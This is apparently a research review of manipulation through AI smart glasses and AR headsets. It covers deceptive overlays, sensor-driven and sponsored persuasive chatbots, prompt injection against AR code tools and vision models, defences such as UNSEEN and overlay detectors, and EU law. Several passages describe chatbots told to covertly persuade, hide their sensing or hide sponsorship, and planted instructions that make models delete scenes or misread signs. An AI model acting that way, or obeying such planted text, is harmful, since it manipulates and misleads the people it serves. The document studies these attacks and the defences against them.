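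The false box was slightly out of place and partly transparent, so people could still see the real one. A wrong click doesn't prove that they thought the false box was real. One participant remembered wondering whether to follow the green outside the screen. Six people also clicked when the headset added a second red box, which gave them no reason to click. Surprise probably explains some of the mistakes.

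Participants found it harder to tell whether sounds were real. Seven of the 20 people whose interviews survived at first mistook the headset's phone noises for real ones. At one level of a memory task, 12 people failed while the noises played, compared with two in an earlier round without them.

These are measured effects on behaviour, but Cheng and colleagues caution against generalising from them. The round with attacks always came last, and they didn't test harmless virtual content, which might have distracted people just as much.

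Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Real?*, used a more convincing headset, the Apple Vision Pro, and more familiar tasks. They told 26 participants that the study was an evaluation of helpful apps, but the apps deceived them. In a building task, virtual copies lay among the real blocks, and touching one started an advertisement. Twenty-two people mistook at least one copy for a real block. In a tidying task, virtual flowers made a bin look like a flowerpot, and 22 people gave up on throwing the rubbish away. Virtual fruit in a file tray was less convincing, and only seven people gave up on that part of the task.

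The shopping task comes closest to commercial manipulation. People chose between pairs of identical products, and the app made the more expensive one look better. For example, one T-shirt carried a virtual Nike logo and the other a virtual "Abibas" logo. At least 19 of the 26 people chose the Nike shirt. If they had picked at random, 19 or more would have chosen it only about 1.4% of the time. This comparison with chance may understate the effect of the logos, because shoppers who saw two plain, identical shirts would presumably have taken the cheaper one. Wang and colleagues didn't run the task without the logos, so the size of the effect is unknown.

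Many participants knew that the logos and patterns were virtual but still based their choices on them. One said that "even a fake pattern provides a psychological boost". They may have been going along with the experiment, since the products differed only in their overlays and price. Shoppers spending their own money might care more that the logo would disappear when they took off the headset.

Twenty-three of the 26 people also walked around a virtual obstacle, such as a folding table, though only three thought it was real. Some of the others worried that it might hide something solid. This complicates Rosenberg's argument, which gives a central role to the brain accepting a virtual object as part of the scene. An object that people recognize as virtual can still change their route when avoiding it takes only a few steps.

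When something odd happened, none of Wang's participants suspected an attack at first, and most of Cheng's assumed a glitch. People in a laboratory have good reason to trust the equipment, but if wearers elsewhere react the same way, tampering could go unreported.

Later work has moved from individuals to teams. *CAESAR* (2026) describes a mixed-reality search-and-rescue exercise for testing attacks on several people at once. Its user study added delays to the display, which is closer to sabotage than to deception, and found effects on performance and behaviour.

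In some studies of augmented reality, the participants don't use it. *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (2025) tested manipulative designs by showing people videos online. Katz (2023), in *User Susceptibility to Social Engineering in AR Environments*, showed 20 people PowerPoint slides of AR apps and asked which pop-up messages they would click. Fifteen strongly favoured a message from a contact over a software update. Because Katz's study used no real app and had no comparison outside AR, it can't show whether AR makes people easier to deceive.

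### Making another person seem friendlier

A device could also influence the wearer by changing how someone else appears. Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues tested this in video calls for *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (2024). Thirty-one single people each had four speed dates lasting four minutes. Software made each person's smile look slightly bigger or smaller on the other's screen. It changed both smiles in the same direction in two of the dates and in opposite directions in the other two.

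People thought their date liked them more when the software had enlarged the date's smile. They were most attracted to each other when it had enlarged both smiles. Attraction was then more than 0.55 standard deviations higher than when it had enlarged one smile and shrunk the other, a moderate effect. No one consciously noticed the alteration, and people didn't rate the enlarged smiles as significantly more smiling. Matching smiles also mattered, since people rated conversations as better when the software had shrunk both smiles than when it had altered them in opposite directions.

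This is good evidence that a hidden change to a face can alter what people feel during a free conversation. However, it concerns attraction, and someone can find a date attractive without trusting them with money. The method also depends on software between the two people, and the effect was strongest when both saw an enlarged smile. A headset that shows its wearer live video could in principle alter the face across the table, but the other person would still see the wearer as they are, with a headset over their eyes.

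Sound requires much less equipment. In *Audio Personas*, Tao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 64 people wear headphones that let in room noise. Participants watched two research assistants walk back and forth in front of them and later showed each one a written answer. Half the participants heard sounds that seemed to come from the assistants' bodies. One assistant had a pleasant sound, a brook or a forest, and the other had buzzing or a hurricane. The assistants behaved neutrally and didn't know which sound they had.

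Background sounds without words affected how these participants judged a stranger. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the assistant with the pleasant sound higher for social attraction (3.27 against 2.75) and lower for threat (1.47 against 2.09). He also scored higher on a combined measure of competence, likability and trustworthiness (3.42 against 3.08).

It is less clear that the effect came from attaching the sound to the person. The other participants heard the same sounds from fixed points in the room. Their ratings leaned the same way, but less, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The experiment had no silent group for comparison. Tao and colleagues had also told participants that they might hear sounds people had chosen for themselves, so participants could reasonably have treated buzzing as a clue to someone's personality. A provider or outsider who secretly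 added the sound would be exploiting that reasoning, but the experiment didn't test secretly added sounds.

### Does a visible assistant win more trust?

The virtual spokespeople that Rosenberg predicts would add a body to the assistant's voice. The available comparisons don't show that a body increases trust.

*An Embodied AR Navigation Agent* (2025) is the closest match, because it combined augmented reality with a language model. People found their way using guidance from a virtual human or the same guidance in another form. They judged the system more intelligent and coherent when they could see the agent, but their trust did not differ substantially. The agent had a fixed set of movements that didn't fully adapt to the situation, and a more lifelike one might do better.

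*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) evaluated AI agents for emotional support. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for voice alone and 7.05 for a virtual human. The standard deviations were 1.5 or more, much larger than the gap between the averages, so the result is little evidence that people trust either one more.

A physical body doesn't necessarily make an assistant seem more helpful or trustworthy. In *Botson* (2026), people compared a low-cost robot with a voice assistant that used the same model, GPT-4o. They rated the voice assistant more helpful (4.33 against 2.83), but on average trusted neither more to give correct answers. The voice assistant sounded more natural, which may explain its higher helpfulness rating.

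These are small, varied studies of honest assistants, and the wider literature doesn't make up for those limits. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in humanlike agents, found that most studies used still images or videos instead of letting people interact with an agent. However, there is so far no evidence that wearers of audio glasses are safer because their assistant has no face.

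### A chatbot that reads heart rate and pupils

One experiment comes close to testing Rosenberg's control loop, which depends on live sensing. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset with built-in heart-rate and pupil sensors. Each person had four spoken conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. The chatbot argued against opinions the person had chosen from a list covering subjects such as education and the cost of living.

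In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other half, it received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout and didn't learn about the sensing until halfway through.

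Before they knew, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Across all the conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift in opinion of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. People moved at least one point towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, compared with 12 of 46 without.

The body signals may not explain the whole effect, because Wei and colleagues added and removed the extra instructions along with them. In their earlier check, judges saw emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 cases when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instruction alone. The signals clearly changed the replies, but this doesn't show that they carried accurate information about the person. Random numbers with the same instruction might have worked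 equally well.

The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had the signals. About 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% without sensing. A chatbot that asks less and asserts more may be more persuasive. If so, a developer could get the same benefit by telling it to ask fewer questions.

After the researchers revealed the sensing, its advantage in perceived persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. Participants may have grown wary, or they may have been tired, since this part always came second. The effect on their opinions did not clearly shrink. People might therefore find a persuader less convincing once they know it monitors their bodies, yet still move towards its view, though 24 participants are too few to settle that.

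### How persuasive are chatbots without glasses?

The experiments on ordinary chatbots are far larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. A conversation with a leading model of the time moved people's agreement with a statement by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

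GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more in conversation than with a 200-word written message. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Researchers disagreed until recently about whether language models were more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with cash prizes and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. In a related test with real money, it was more than three times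 as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had received extra coaching.

This limit matters for a wearer who repeats an AI's suggestions aloud, because the other person hears only as much as the wearer can say. It also matters for an assistant that speaks in the wearer's ear, since a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to hear at 150 words a minute. Even with the limit, the AI matched coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people. A wearer who could deliver the restricted AI's words without losing their effect might become about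 twice as persuasive. No one has shown that a wearer can do that, and the experiment used typed political discussions.

A shopping experiment found a larger effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked one book in five as sponsored. The table shows how often participants chose a sponsored book, and what share of the books they identified as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero in that share.

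| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

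Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but a chatbot that argued for them nearly tripled their share compared with search. The warning and labels had no statistically clear effect on people's choices. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less effective, though it still did much better than placement alone.

The book was free, so the result is limited evidence about larger purchases. Salvi and colleagues also let people swap it for a dollar, and most people in every group did. Those who had faced active persuasion were about as willing to keep their book as the others. After the researchers explained the trick, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points.

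For the provider of AI glasses, this experiment is more worrying than the one on heart rate. The chatbots needed only an instruction from whoever ran them, without body sensors or virtual people in a coffeehouse.

Other results suggest that the effect depends on the topic and on whether beliefs or behavior are measured. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models explicitly instructed to manipulate people. In conversations about finance, the odds that a person's existing belief grew stronger were 4.76 times those in the control group. In conversations about health, they were 1.04 times those in the control group, which is practically no difference. In finance, the effect on what people did with money was smaller than the effect on their beliefs, with odds 1.52 times those in the control group.

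### Does it help to know the person?

SEAR and PhySE build a profile of the target because their designers expect personal details to make the wearer more convincing. In political persuasion, such details have added little. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of giving models information about the person, such as their initial opinion, reasons for it, age, gender and party. On average, this information increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points out of 100, and no method added more than one point.

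A better-known result seems to contradict this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, in which 900 people debated with GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. The same paper gives GPT-4's success rate as 64.4%. Increasing even odds by 81.2% gives a probability of 64.4%, so the two figures appear to describe one result. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so isolating the value of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

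In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), AI-written charity appeals tailored to the reader raised more than generic ones in one study but not the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. This is some evidence that a device with a mistaken profile of its wearer could leave them worse off than a device with no profile.

The models in these experiments used personal details to choose arguments, while SEAR uses them to build rapport, so the results don't refute SEAR's approach. Knowing that a buyer likes rowing may not improve an argument about taxes, but it might still help a salesman start a friendly conversation. The results do weaken the broader claim that an AI becomes far more persuasive as it learns more about its target.

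### What live sensing would have to add

Suppose a chatbot without sensors shifts people's views by 10 points. If live sensing added only as much as personal information does in text, 0.43 points, the total would be 10.43, and regulators would have little reason to treat glasses differently from a phone. Sensing would have to add 2.5 points, almost six times as much as personal information, to make the chatbot a quarter more persuasive. It would have to add 10 points, about 23 times as much, to double the effect, which the more alarming predictions about AR seem to require.

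Rough arithmetic puts the result from Wei and colleagues on the same scale. A seven-point scale spans six points, so a shift of 0.57 covers 9.5% of it.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Telling it to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Heart-rate and pupil sensing, with instructions to use it | 9.5 | 1 to 18 |

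The effect of sensing is uncertain. The estimate would mean that sensing nearly doubles a chatbot's persuasiveness, which would justify Rosenberg's concern, but the interval runs from an effect smaller than that of asking for more facts to one larger than that of most entire conversations. The first two rows come from tens of thousands of people, while the third comes from 24, who were asked different questions and answered on different scales. Small experiments that find a clear effect also tend to overestimate it.

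Sensing could plausibly aid persuasion more than a profile does. A profile describes a person before the conversation starts, while sensors might reveal that the last argument annoyed them. An advertiser could use that to abandon a failing argument early. But a chatbot already learns a lot from people's replies. Sensors would have to add something to a reply such as "I don't agree, because my rent went up", and a change in pupil size is much harder to interpret. Current consumer glasses also lack such sensors.

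The better timing that glasses allow could matter more than any body sensor, but none of the large chatbot experiments tested it.

### Which combinations remain untested

Researchers have built glasses that offer advice without being asked. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes AiGet, which uses the wearer's gaze, surroundings and profile to bring up facts during everyday activities. The survey treats timing, interruption and user control as the main design problems for such assistants. These problems concern how to make the advice useful. People may accept advice that doesn't help them, and *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) warns designers against treating every accepted suggestion as evidence of benefit.

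No published experiment appears to have given an augmented reality assistant a hidden sponsor and measured what wearers bought. The e-book study tested a hidden sponsor on a screen, and the Vision Pro study tested misleading logos with no one arguing for the product. Neither tested how shoppers respond when they hear a biased recommendation while looking at the shelf.

Virtual people with a hidden purpose also seem to be untested. The navigation agent was a virtual human with a language model, but it gave honest directions. Wei's virtual-reality chatbot had no body and argued openly for a position. Rosenberg's couple in the coffeehouse would combine a language model, a realistic appearance, live sensing and a concealed sponsor. No experiment has combined more than two of these.

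Researchers have measured how often text planted by outsiders misleads a model, but not how often a wearer then takes the wrong exit or eats the wrong food. SEAR and its successors combined glasses, a model and a wearer who intends to manipulate the person they are facing, but they lack the comparison needed to isolate the AI's effect on trust.

An assistant could also turn its wearer against someone else, for instance by telling the wearer privately that the person across the table seems nervous or is avoiding the question. In the headphone experiment, buzzing noises were enough to make a stranger seem more threatening. We don't know how a plausible remark from a trusted assistant would affect a job interview or a first date.

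## Can technical defences detect or block this?

Researchers have built defences against a wearer who deceives the person they face, and against an outsider who tampers with what the wearer sees. They have done much less about a provider that misleads its own customers. Most of these defences work only if a particular company installs them:

| Defence | Whom it is meant to stop | Who has to install it |
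|---|---|---|
| Face check before data leaves the glasses | The wearer | The maker of the glasses |
| Removing protected people from a model's knowledge | The wearer | The model's developer |
| Filter on suggested lines | The wearer | The assistant's developer |
| Recording light or face blurring | The wearer | The maker of the glasses |
| Check for hostile code | An outsider | The application's developer |
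| Detector of misleading overlays | An outsider | The headset's maker or an application's developer |
| Visible marks on virtual objects | An outsider | The headset's maker |

### How UNSEEN works

The first three defences in the table form a single system, UNSEEN (April 2026), from a team that overlaps with SEAR's. Each addresses a different step of SEAR: recognising the target, building a profile and suggesting what to say.

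The face check runs on the glasses themselves, a pair of RayNeo X3 Pro. Software finds a face in the camera's picture, crops it and converts it into a list of numbers describing its appearance. It then compares those numbers with the ones stored for enrolled people, and the glasses send the data on only if the similarity reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the check wrongly accept more people but wrongly reject fewer. The researchers don't report how often either error occurs.

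*UNSEEN* is also unclear about who should enrol. It describes the enrolled faces as "protected", but under its formula the glasses release data about faces that match an enrolled face and block data about all others. If the software follows the formula, the enrolled people must be those who have agreed to be sensed, and strangers are protected without enrolling.

The second layer uses unlearning, which means retraining a model so that it loses specific knowledge. The developer prepares a "forget" set, with examples of the protected people, and a "retain" set of examples that the model should still handle normally. Training then minimises this quantity:

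$$\mathcal{L} = \text{Huber}\big(H_{\text{new}}(x_f),\ \gamma v\big) + \beta\,\text{Huber}\big(H_{\text{new}}(x_r),\ H_{\text{old}}(x_r)\big)$$

$H$ is a model's internal representation of an example, and Huber is a distance measure that limits the influence of extreme cases. The first term pushes the new model's representation of a protected person, $x_f$, towards a random vector $v$, so that the face no longer leads the model to useful information. $\gamma$ scales that vector using the size of the original representation. The second term keeps the representation of a retained example, $x_r$, close to the original model's. $\beta$ sets how much retaining matters compared with forgetting.

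To limit the damage to other abilities, training changes only the small share of the model that matters most for the data to be forgotten, for example 1%. The researchers show a plot for two people in which the forgotten person's representations scatter while the other person's stay in place. The researchers conclude that an attacker could not feasibly reconstruct the forgotten identity, but a plot can't establish that.

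Unlearning also doesn't remove anything from the internet. SEAR looks up posts that someone has already collected, so its model doesn't need to have been trained on information about the target. A wearer could identify the target with separate face-search software and give the results to the model as text.

The filter is supposed to catch what gets past the other two layers by checking each suggestion before the wearer sees it. If the suggestion mentions a protected person, the filter replaces it with a safe message. If it doesn't, but the conversation seems to put privacy at risk, the filter edits it. A suggestion to "bring up rowing" names no one, so the filter also compares the suggestion and its context with a stored profile of each protected person. The researchers don't report how accurate this comparison is. Awkwardly, it also requires people to give the company a profile of themselves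 to stop others from using one.

### Did UNSEEN protect the conversation or spoil it?

The researchers tested UNSEEN with 60 participants and compared it with SEAR. Under SEAR, 85% to 93.3% of people said they were likely to respond to the attacker, depending on the form of contact. Under UNSEEN, everyone said they were "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to respond, whether the contact came through a photo link, social app, text message or phone call.

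The experience scores suggest a less flattering explanation for these zeros:

| Version | Average experience score, out of 5 |
|---|---:|
| UNSEEN with all three layers | 1.12 |
| Without the filter | 1.60 |
| Without unlearning | 1.70 |
| Without the face check | 2.22 |
| Unaided conversation, from the SEAR study | 3.03 |
| SEAR with no defence | 4.73 |

The researchers treat a lower score as a better defence, but a defence that only took away the AI's help should have returned the score to about 3. Full UNSEEN scored almost as low as the scale allows. Its average and spread are consistent with 53 people giving the lowest mark of 1 and seven giving a 2.

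Something therefore made these conversations much worse than an ordinary chat. Ratings of how natural the opening was fell from 4.52 under SEAR to 2.15, and ratings of the attacker's sincerity from 4.48 to 2.23. The attackers may have stood waiting for suggestions, or read out the filter's replacement messages. Either would make a target less willing to take a call later, even if UNSEEN had hidden no personal information.

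The researchers call this worse experience "desirable for defense", but that holds only if attackers keep using the broken assistant, and a real attacker could ignore it and carry on talking. The useful comparison is therefore with people's willingness to respond after an unaided conversation. The researchers list that conversation among their six conditions but publish no willingness figures for it.

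The scores for separate layers are also hard to interpret because the description of the experiment lists versions with only one layer switched on, while the results describe versions with one layer switched off. If the results are labelled correctly, the face check contributed most, since removing it raised the score by 1.10 points. If the labels are wrong, the scores don't support that conclusion.

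### How long the protection takes

The filter takes 12.5 seconds on average and up to 22.6 seconds, while SEAR takes 2.8 seconds on average to produce a suggestion. A 12.5-second pause could ruin a conversation even without the other layers, and it would also affect honest wearers who wanted advice.

The published total of 45.4 seconds for UNSEEN is wrong. The face check averages 0.6 seconds, the unlearned model 22.3 and the filter 12.5, which adds up to about 35.4 seconds. The correct total would make UNSEEN about 23% faster than SEAR, which takes 46.2 seconds, instead of 1.7% faster. But SEAR spends most of its time building a profile, which it does only once, while the wearer would have to wait for the filter with every suggestion.

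The researchers explain that profiling takes less time with the unlearned model because it writes a profile directly from its own knowledge, while SEAR looks up records. The time saving therefore doesn't come from better protection either. It also means the researchers changed the attack when they added the defence, so the experiment doesn't show how well unlearning works against SEAR's original method.

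The reported timings for the face check can't all be correct. The average is given as 612 milliseconds, but 90% of checks are listed as finishing within 421 milliseconds and the slowest as taking 741. Even if 90% had taken the full 421 milliseconds and the rest 741, the average would be only 453.

### Would an attacker install it?

The researchers argue that UNSEEN is practical because any one participating company can enforce part of it, and that an attacker would have to get around several controls instead of one. This holds for someone who uses an unmodified commercial assistant. A wearer who writes their own software can leave out the filter and avoid the unlearning by choosing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. SEAR ran on a desktop computer.

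The face check is harder to remove if the manufacturer builds it into closed glasses, but the attacker could buy another brand or use a hidden camera. UNSEEN might still deter casual misuse. Whether that justifies using it depends on how much it disrupts ordinary uses, such as telling a blind wearer who has just walked in. The researchers report no test of such uses.

A few older ideas let the target act without the manufacturer's help. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes FacePET, a wearable device that blinds cameras with infrared light. The target would not have to rely on the attacker's software, but would have to wear the device whenever they might meet someone with camera glasses. Other systems broadcast a person's wish not to be recorded, which helps only if the glasses are programmed to comply.

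### Do people notice the recording light?

The light on the frame is the only one of these defences that most buyers of camera glasses already have. It protects someone only if it comes on whenever the camera records and the person notices and understands it.

Makers can make the recording light on smart glasses harder to defeat. In July 2026, Meta announced that its glasses would disable the camera if someone tampered with the light, according to *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses* (Moon, 2026). The change was partly a response to businesses that charged to remove the light, according to *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings* (Sweezy, 2026). Wearers could also cover the light after they started recording, because the glasses checked for a covered light only when recording began. Meta began releasing a fix in August, according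 to *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (Schenck, 2026).

Whether people notice the light is a separate problem. The best measurements come from laptops. For *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues secretly switched on the webcam for ten seconds while 98 people worked. When asked afterwards, 45% reported that the light had come on during a computer task, but only 5% reported it for a paper task in front of the same laptop. Without a prompt, the figures were 28% and zero. Of the 44 people who reported the light for the computer task, 20 did not report that the camera was recording.

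A person talking to someone in glasses looks at the wearer's face, so they might notice a light more often than these laptop users did. But SEAR's wearer can identify the target from across a room, where a small light is much harder to see.

The evidence from glasses is mostly opinions and anecdotes. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) reports that wearers of Meta's glasses in YouTube videos found the white light too subtle in daylight and pointed out that people expect a recording light to be red. Snap's Spectacles have a ring of lights, and one wearer in *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) said that people often asked what the light was, so they had noticed it but didn't know what it meant.

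Wang and colleagues surveyed 525 people in China, 293 as potential bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered the lights sufficient. Many bystanders thought the lights were easy to overlook (41.6%) or that wearers could block them (41.3%). The respondents had just seen photographs showing where the light was, so their answers don't measure how many of them would have noticed it in a real conversation.

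Stronger signals are possible, and 71.7% of the bystanders supported a sound alert. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites an earlier study by Koelle and colleagues, which found that people preferred a physical shutter because they could see it covering the lens. But all of these signals concern recording, so none would reveal that the glasses are coaching the wearer.

### Face blurring protects the wrong person

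Glasses can also blur faces automatically before they store or send a picture. This could stop face recognition even if the target notices nothing. But many designs aim to protect people in the background while leaving the wearer's conversation partner visible. Wang and colleagues describe BystandAR, which uses eye tracking and the direction of sound to distinguish the two. In SEAR's attack, the conversation partner is the target, so such software would presumably leave the target's face visible.

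A stricter version could blur every face unless the person had agreed, much like UNSEEN's face check. It would still need to hide name badges, and it would not hide a name the target said aloud. People also can't tell from the outside whether blurring is active, so although it may protect them, it gives them no reason to trust a stranger's glasses.

### Catching hostile code

Outsiders who attack through software leave instructions and code that a developer could inspect. Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 could inspect these automatically. They used 14 malicious instructions from their attack on LLMR, the Microsoft tool that writes code for virtual objects, along with the code each instruction produced. One was a request for a sphere with an added instruction to delete everything else in the scene.

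GPT-5 received a list of possible dangers and had to answer yes or no. It caught six of 14 cases, four from the instructions and four from the code, with two caught both ways. It did particularly badly on code that changed how objects behaved or leaked data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training included too little code for headsets.

The paper reports no results for harmless code, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The sample is also small, and a newer model might do better. But with only six out of 14 caught, an outsider would usually get past this particular check.

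Zhang and colleagues therefore also advise developers to give outside code less to work with:

- Keep the signals that announce a query to the model private, so that a hostile package can't time its attack.
- Hide the standing instructions given to the model and include warnings about attacks in them.
- Remove virtual text from pictures before sending them to the model, or mark which parts are virtual.
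- Use the strongest model available.

The third measure addresses the false drink label in XR-Objects, because the planted text was virtual and the application could have removed it. It would not stop a paper sticker, which is part of the real scene. The advice on stronger models is less certain, because in the tests with photographs from Meta's glasses, a newer Gemini model gave the wrong exit direction more often than an older one.

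### Detecting misleading overlays

Other detectors examine the picture instead of the code. *ViDDAR* (Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova, 2025) compares the camera's original view with the version that includes virtual content. To detect overlays that hide something, a language model first identifies which real objects matter in that setting, such as a stop sign on a road but not one on a shop shelf. Image-recognition software then locates the object and calculates how much of it the overlay covers. The headset could move the overlay or make it transparent in response.

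Misleading overlays are harder to detect because the software has to interpret what they mean. ViDDAR uses the model to check whether an overlay fits its real surroundings, looks realistic and gives a false impression of an object. For example, a virtual plant placed on a smart speaker could make the speaker look like a flowerpot.

Xiu and Gorlatova built a second detector, VIM-Sense, for attacks such as the motorway sign that changes from Exit 3 to Exit 8. It reads the text in both views and gives it to a language model along with the pictures. The model then works through four questions about what has changed and whether it could mislead someone. In a later benchmark, Xiu and colleagues asked 11 models to spot overlays that contradict each other, using only the view that the wearer sees. The table shows the best accuracy of each detector and of GPT-5, the most accurate model in the benchmark,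 along with GPT-4o as a faster alternative:

| Test | Accuracy | Average delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| ViDDAR, hidden objects | 92.2% | 0.5 s |
| ViDDAR, misleading overlays | 82.5% | 9.6 s |
| VIM-Sense, changed information | 88.9% | 7.1 s |
| GPT-5, contradictory overlays | 88.1% | 19.3 s |
| GPT-4o, contradictory overlays | 84.6% | 7.3 s |

The half-second result excludes the time ViDDAR takes to identify which objects matter, because that step runs beforehand. The slower detectors would be more useful to a shopper comparing boxes than to a driver, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels almost 200 metres during VIM-Sense's average delay. Faster models would help, but the small, fast ones in the benchmark did little better than guessing.

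Accuracy also looks better in these tests than it would in daily life, because about half the scenes given to VIM-Sense and the benchmark models contained an attack. VIM-Sense missed 26 of 241 attacks and wrongly flagged 24 of 211 harmless scenes. If only one overlay in 1,000 were hostile, the same error rates would produce about 114 false alarms for each attack, and most wearers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

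Developers can adjust the balance between missed attacks and false alarms, but only to a point. VIM-Sense's instructions describe the wearer as not easily fooled. When Xiu and Gorlatova described the wearer as easily fooled instead, the model caught 13 more attacks but wrongly flagged 125 harmless scenes, up from 24.

None of these experiments tested whether a warning stops a wearer from acting on a false overlay. Xiu and colleagues plan to use a headset to study how people react to both the attacks and the detector.

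### Marking what is virtual

A headset's operating system combines virtual content with the camera's picture, so it can identify which parts of the view are virtual. It could draw an outline around everything an application adds. The driver looking at Exit 8 would then see that some strokes of the number weren't on the sign. This could be faster and more reliable than using a language model to detect the additions, provided that applications couldn't remove or imitate the outline.

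The detector studies didn't test whether wearers notice such marks. The webcam experiment suggests they might, since a large symbol on the laptop's screen raised the share of people who noticed the recording to 93% during computer tasks and 59% during paper tasks. But a busy view could contain dozens of outlined objects, and people might stop noticing them.

Noticing a mark may not be enough either. In the Vision Pro experiment, some people knew that the logo on a shirt was virtual and still preferred that shirt. Marks should therefore work better against false information, such as a wrong exit number, than against overlays that make a product more attractive. They also don't protect users of audio glasses, who hear false information in the assistant's ordinary voice.

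Marks and detectors offer little protection if the provider is deceiving the wearer. Xiu and colleagues explicitly assume that the operating system and cloud services are trustworthy. A dishonest provider could leave its own advertisements unmarked or withhold the original camera view that ViDDAR and VIM-Sense need for comparison. If its assistant recommended a sponsor's coffee aloud, there would be no overlay to detect.

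## What do the law and company rules already forbid?

A fraudster in AI glasses could follow an assistant's suggestions to befriend someone and later empty that person's savings account. An assistant could recommend a $40 kettle because the shop pays a fee, without mentioning the fee or that the same kettle is $36 elsewhere. An outsider could make a headset label a dessert as nut-free when it contains nuts.

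All three are probably illegal in the European Union and the United States, but mainly under general laws on fraud, advertising and tampering. The EU also specifically bans manipulative AI, but that ban probably doesn't cover the kettle, and it fits the other two examples awkwardly.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The ban is part of the AI Act and has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

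- **AI system:** Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- **Technique:** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distortion:** The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. An effect of this kind is enough, even if nobody intended it.
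- **Harm:** The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may interpret the ban differently.

The ban applies to any AI system, including one in glasses. The European Commission names virtual reality among the technologies that increase the risk of subliminal manipulation. Some of its other examples would also work in a headset, such as background sound that changes someone's mood. Another is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another, much like Rosenberg's virtual spotlight on an expensive product. These techniques are illegal only if they also meet the conditions on distortion and harm.

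Distortion is plausible in the kettle example, given how strongly the persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment steered people's choices. But the example fails the harm requirement because each buyer loses only $4. The guidelines consider the number of victims but also require a significant effect on each individual, so a million small losses probably don't add up to a violation. A man who buys a car he can't afford after overhearing Rosenberg's simulated couple would have a stronger case.

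EU consumer law fits the kettle case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, and hiding a commercial purpose can count as misleading. According to the guidelines, consumer law doesn't require significant harm. An authority also doesn't have to prove that the practice changed anyone's decision.

The fraudster's victim clearly suffers significant harm. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from some of the Act's duties, but the guidelines exclude criminals from that exemption. It is less clear whether the technique is covered, because the guidelines' example is a chatbot that imitates a friend's voice, whereas in SEAR a human speaks the AI's lines. A court could find that the system deceives the victim through the wearer, or that only the wearer does.

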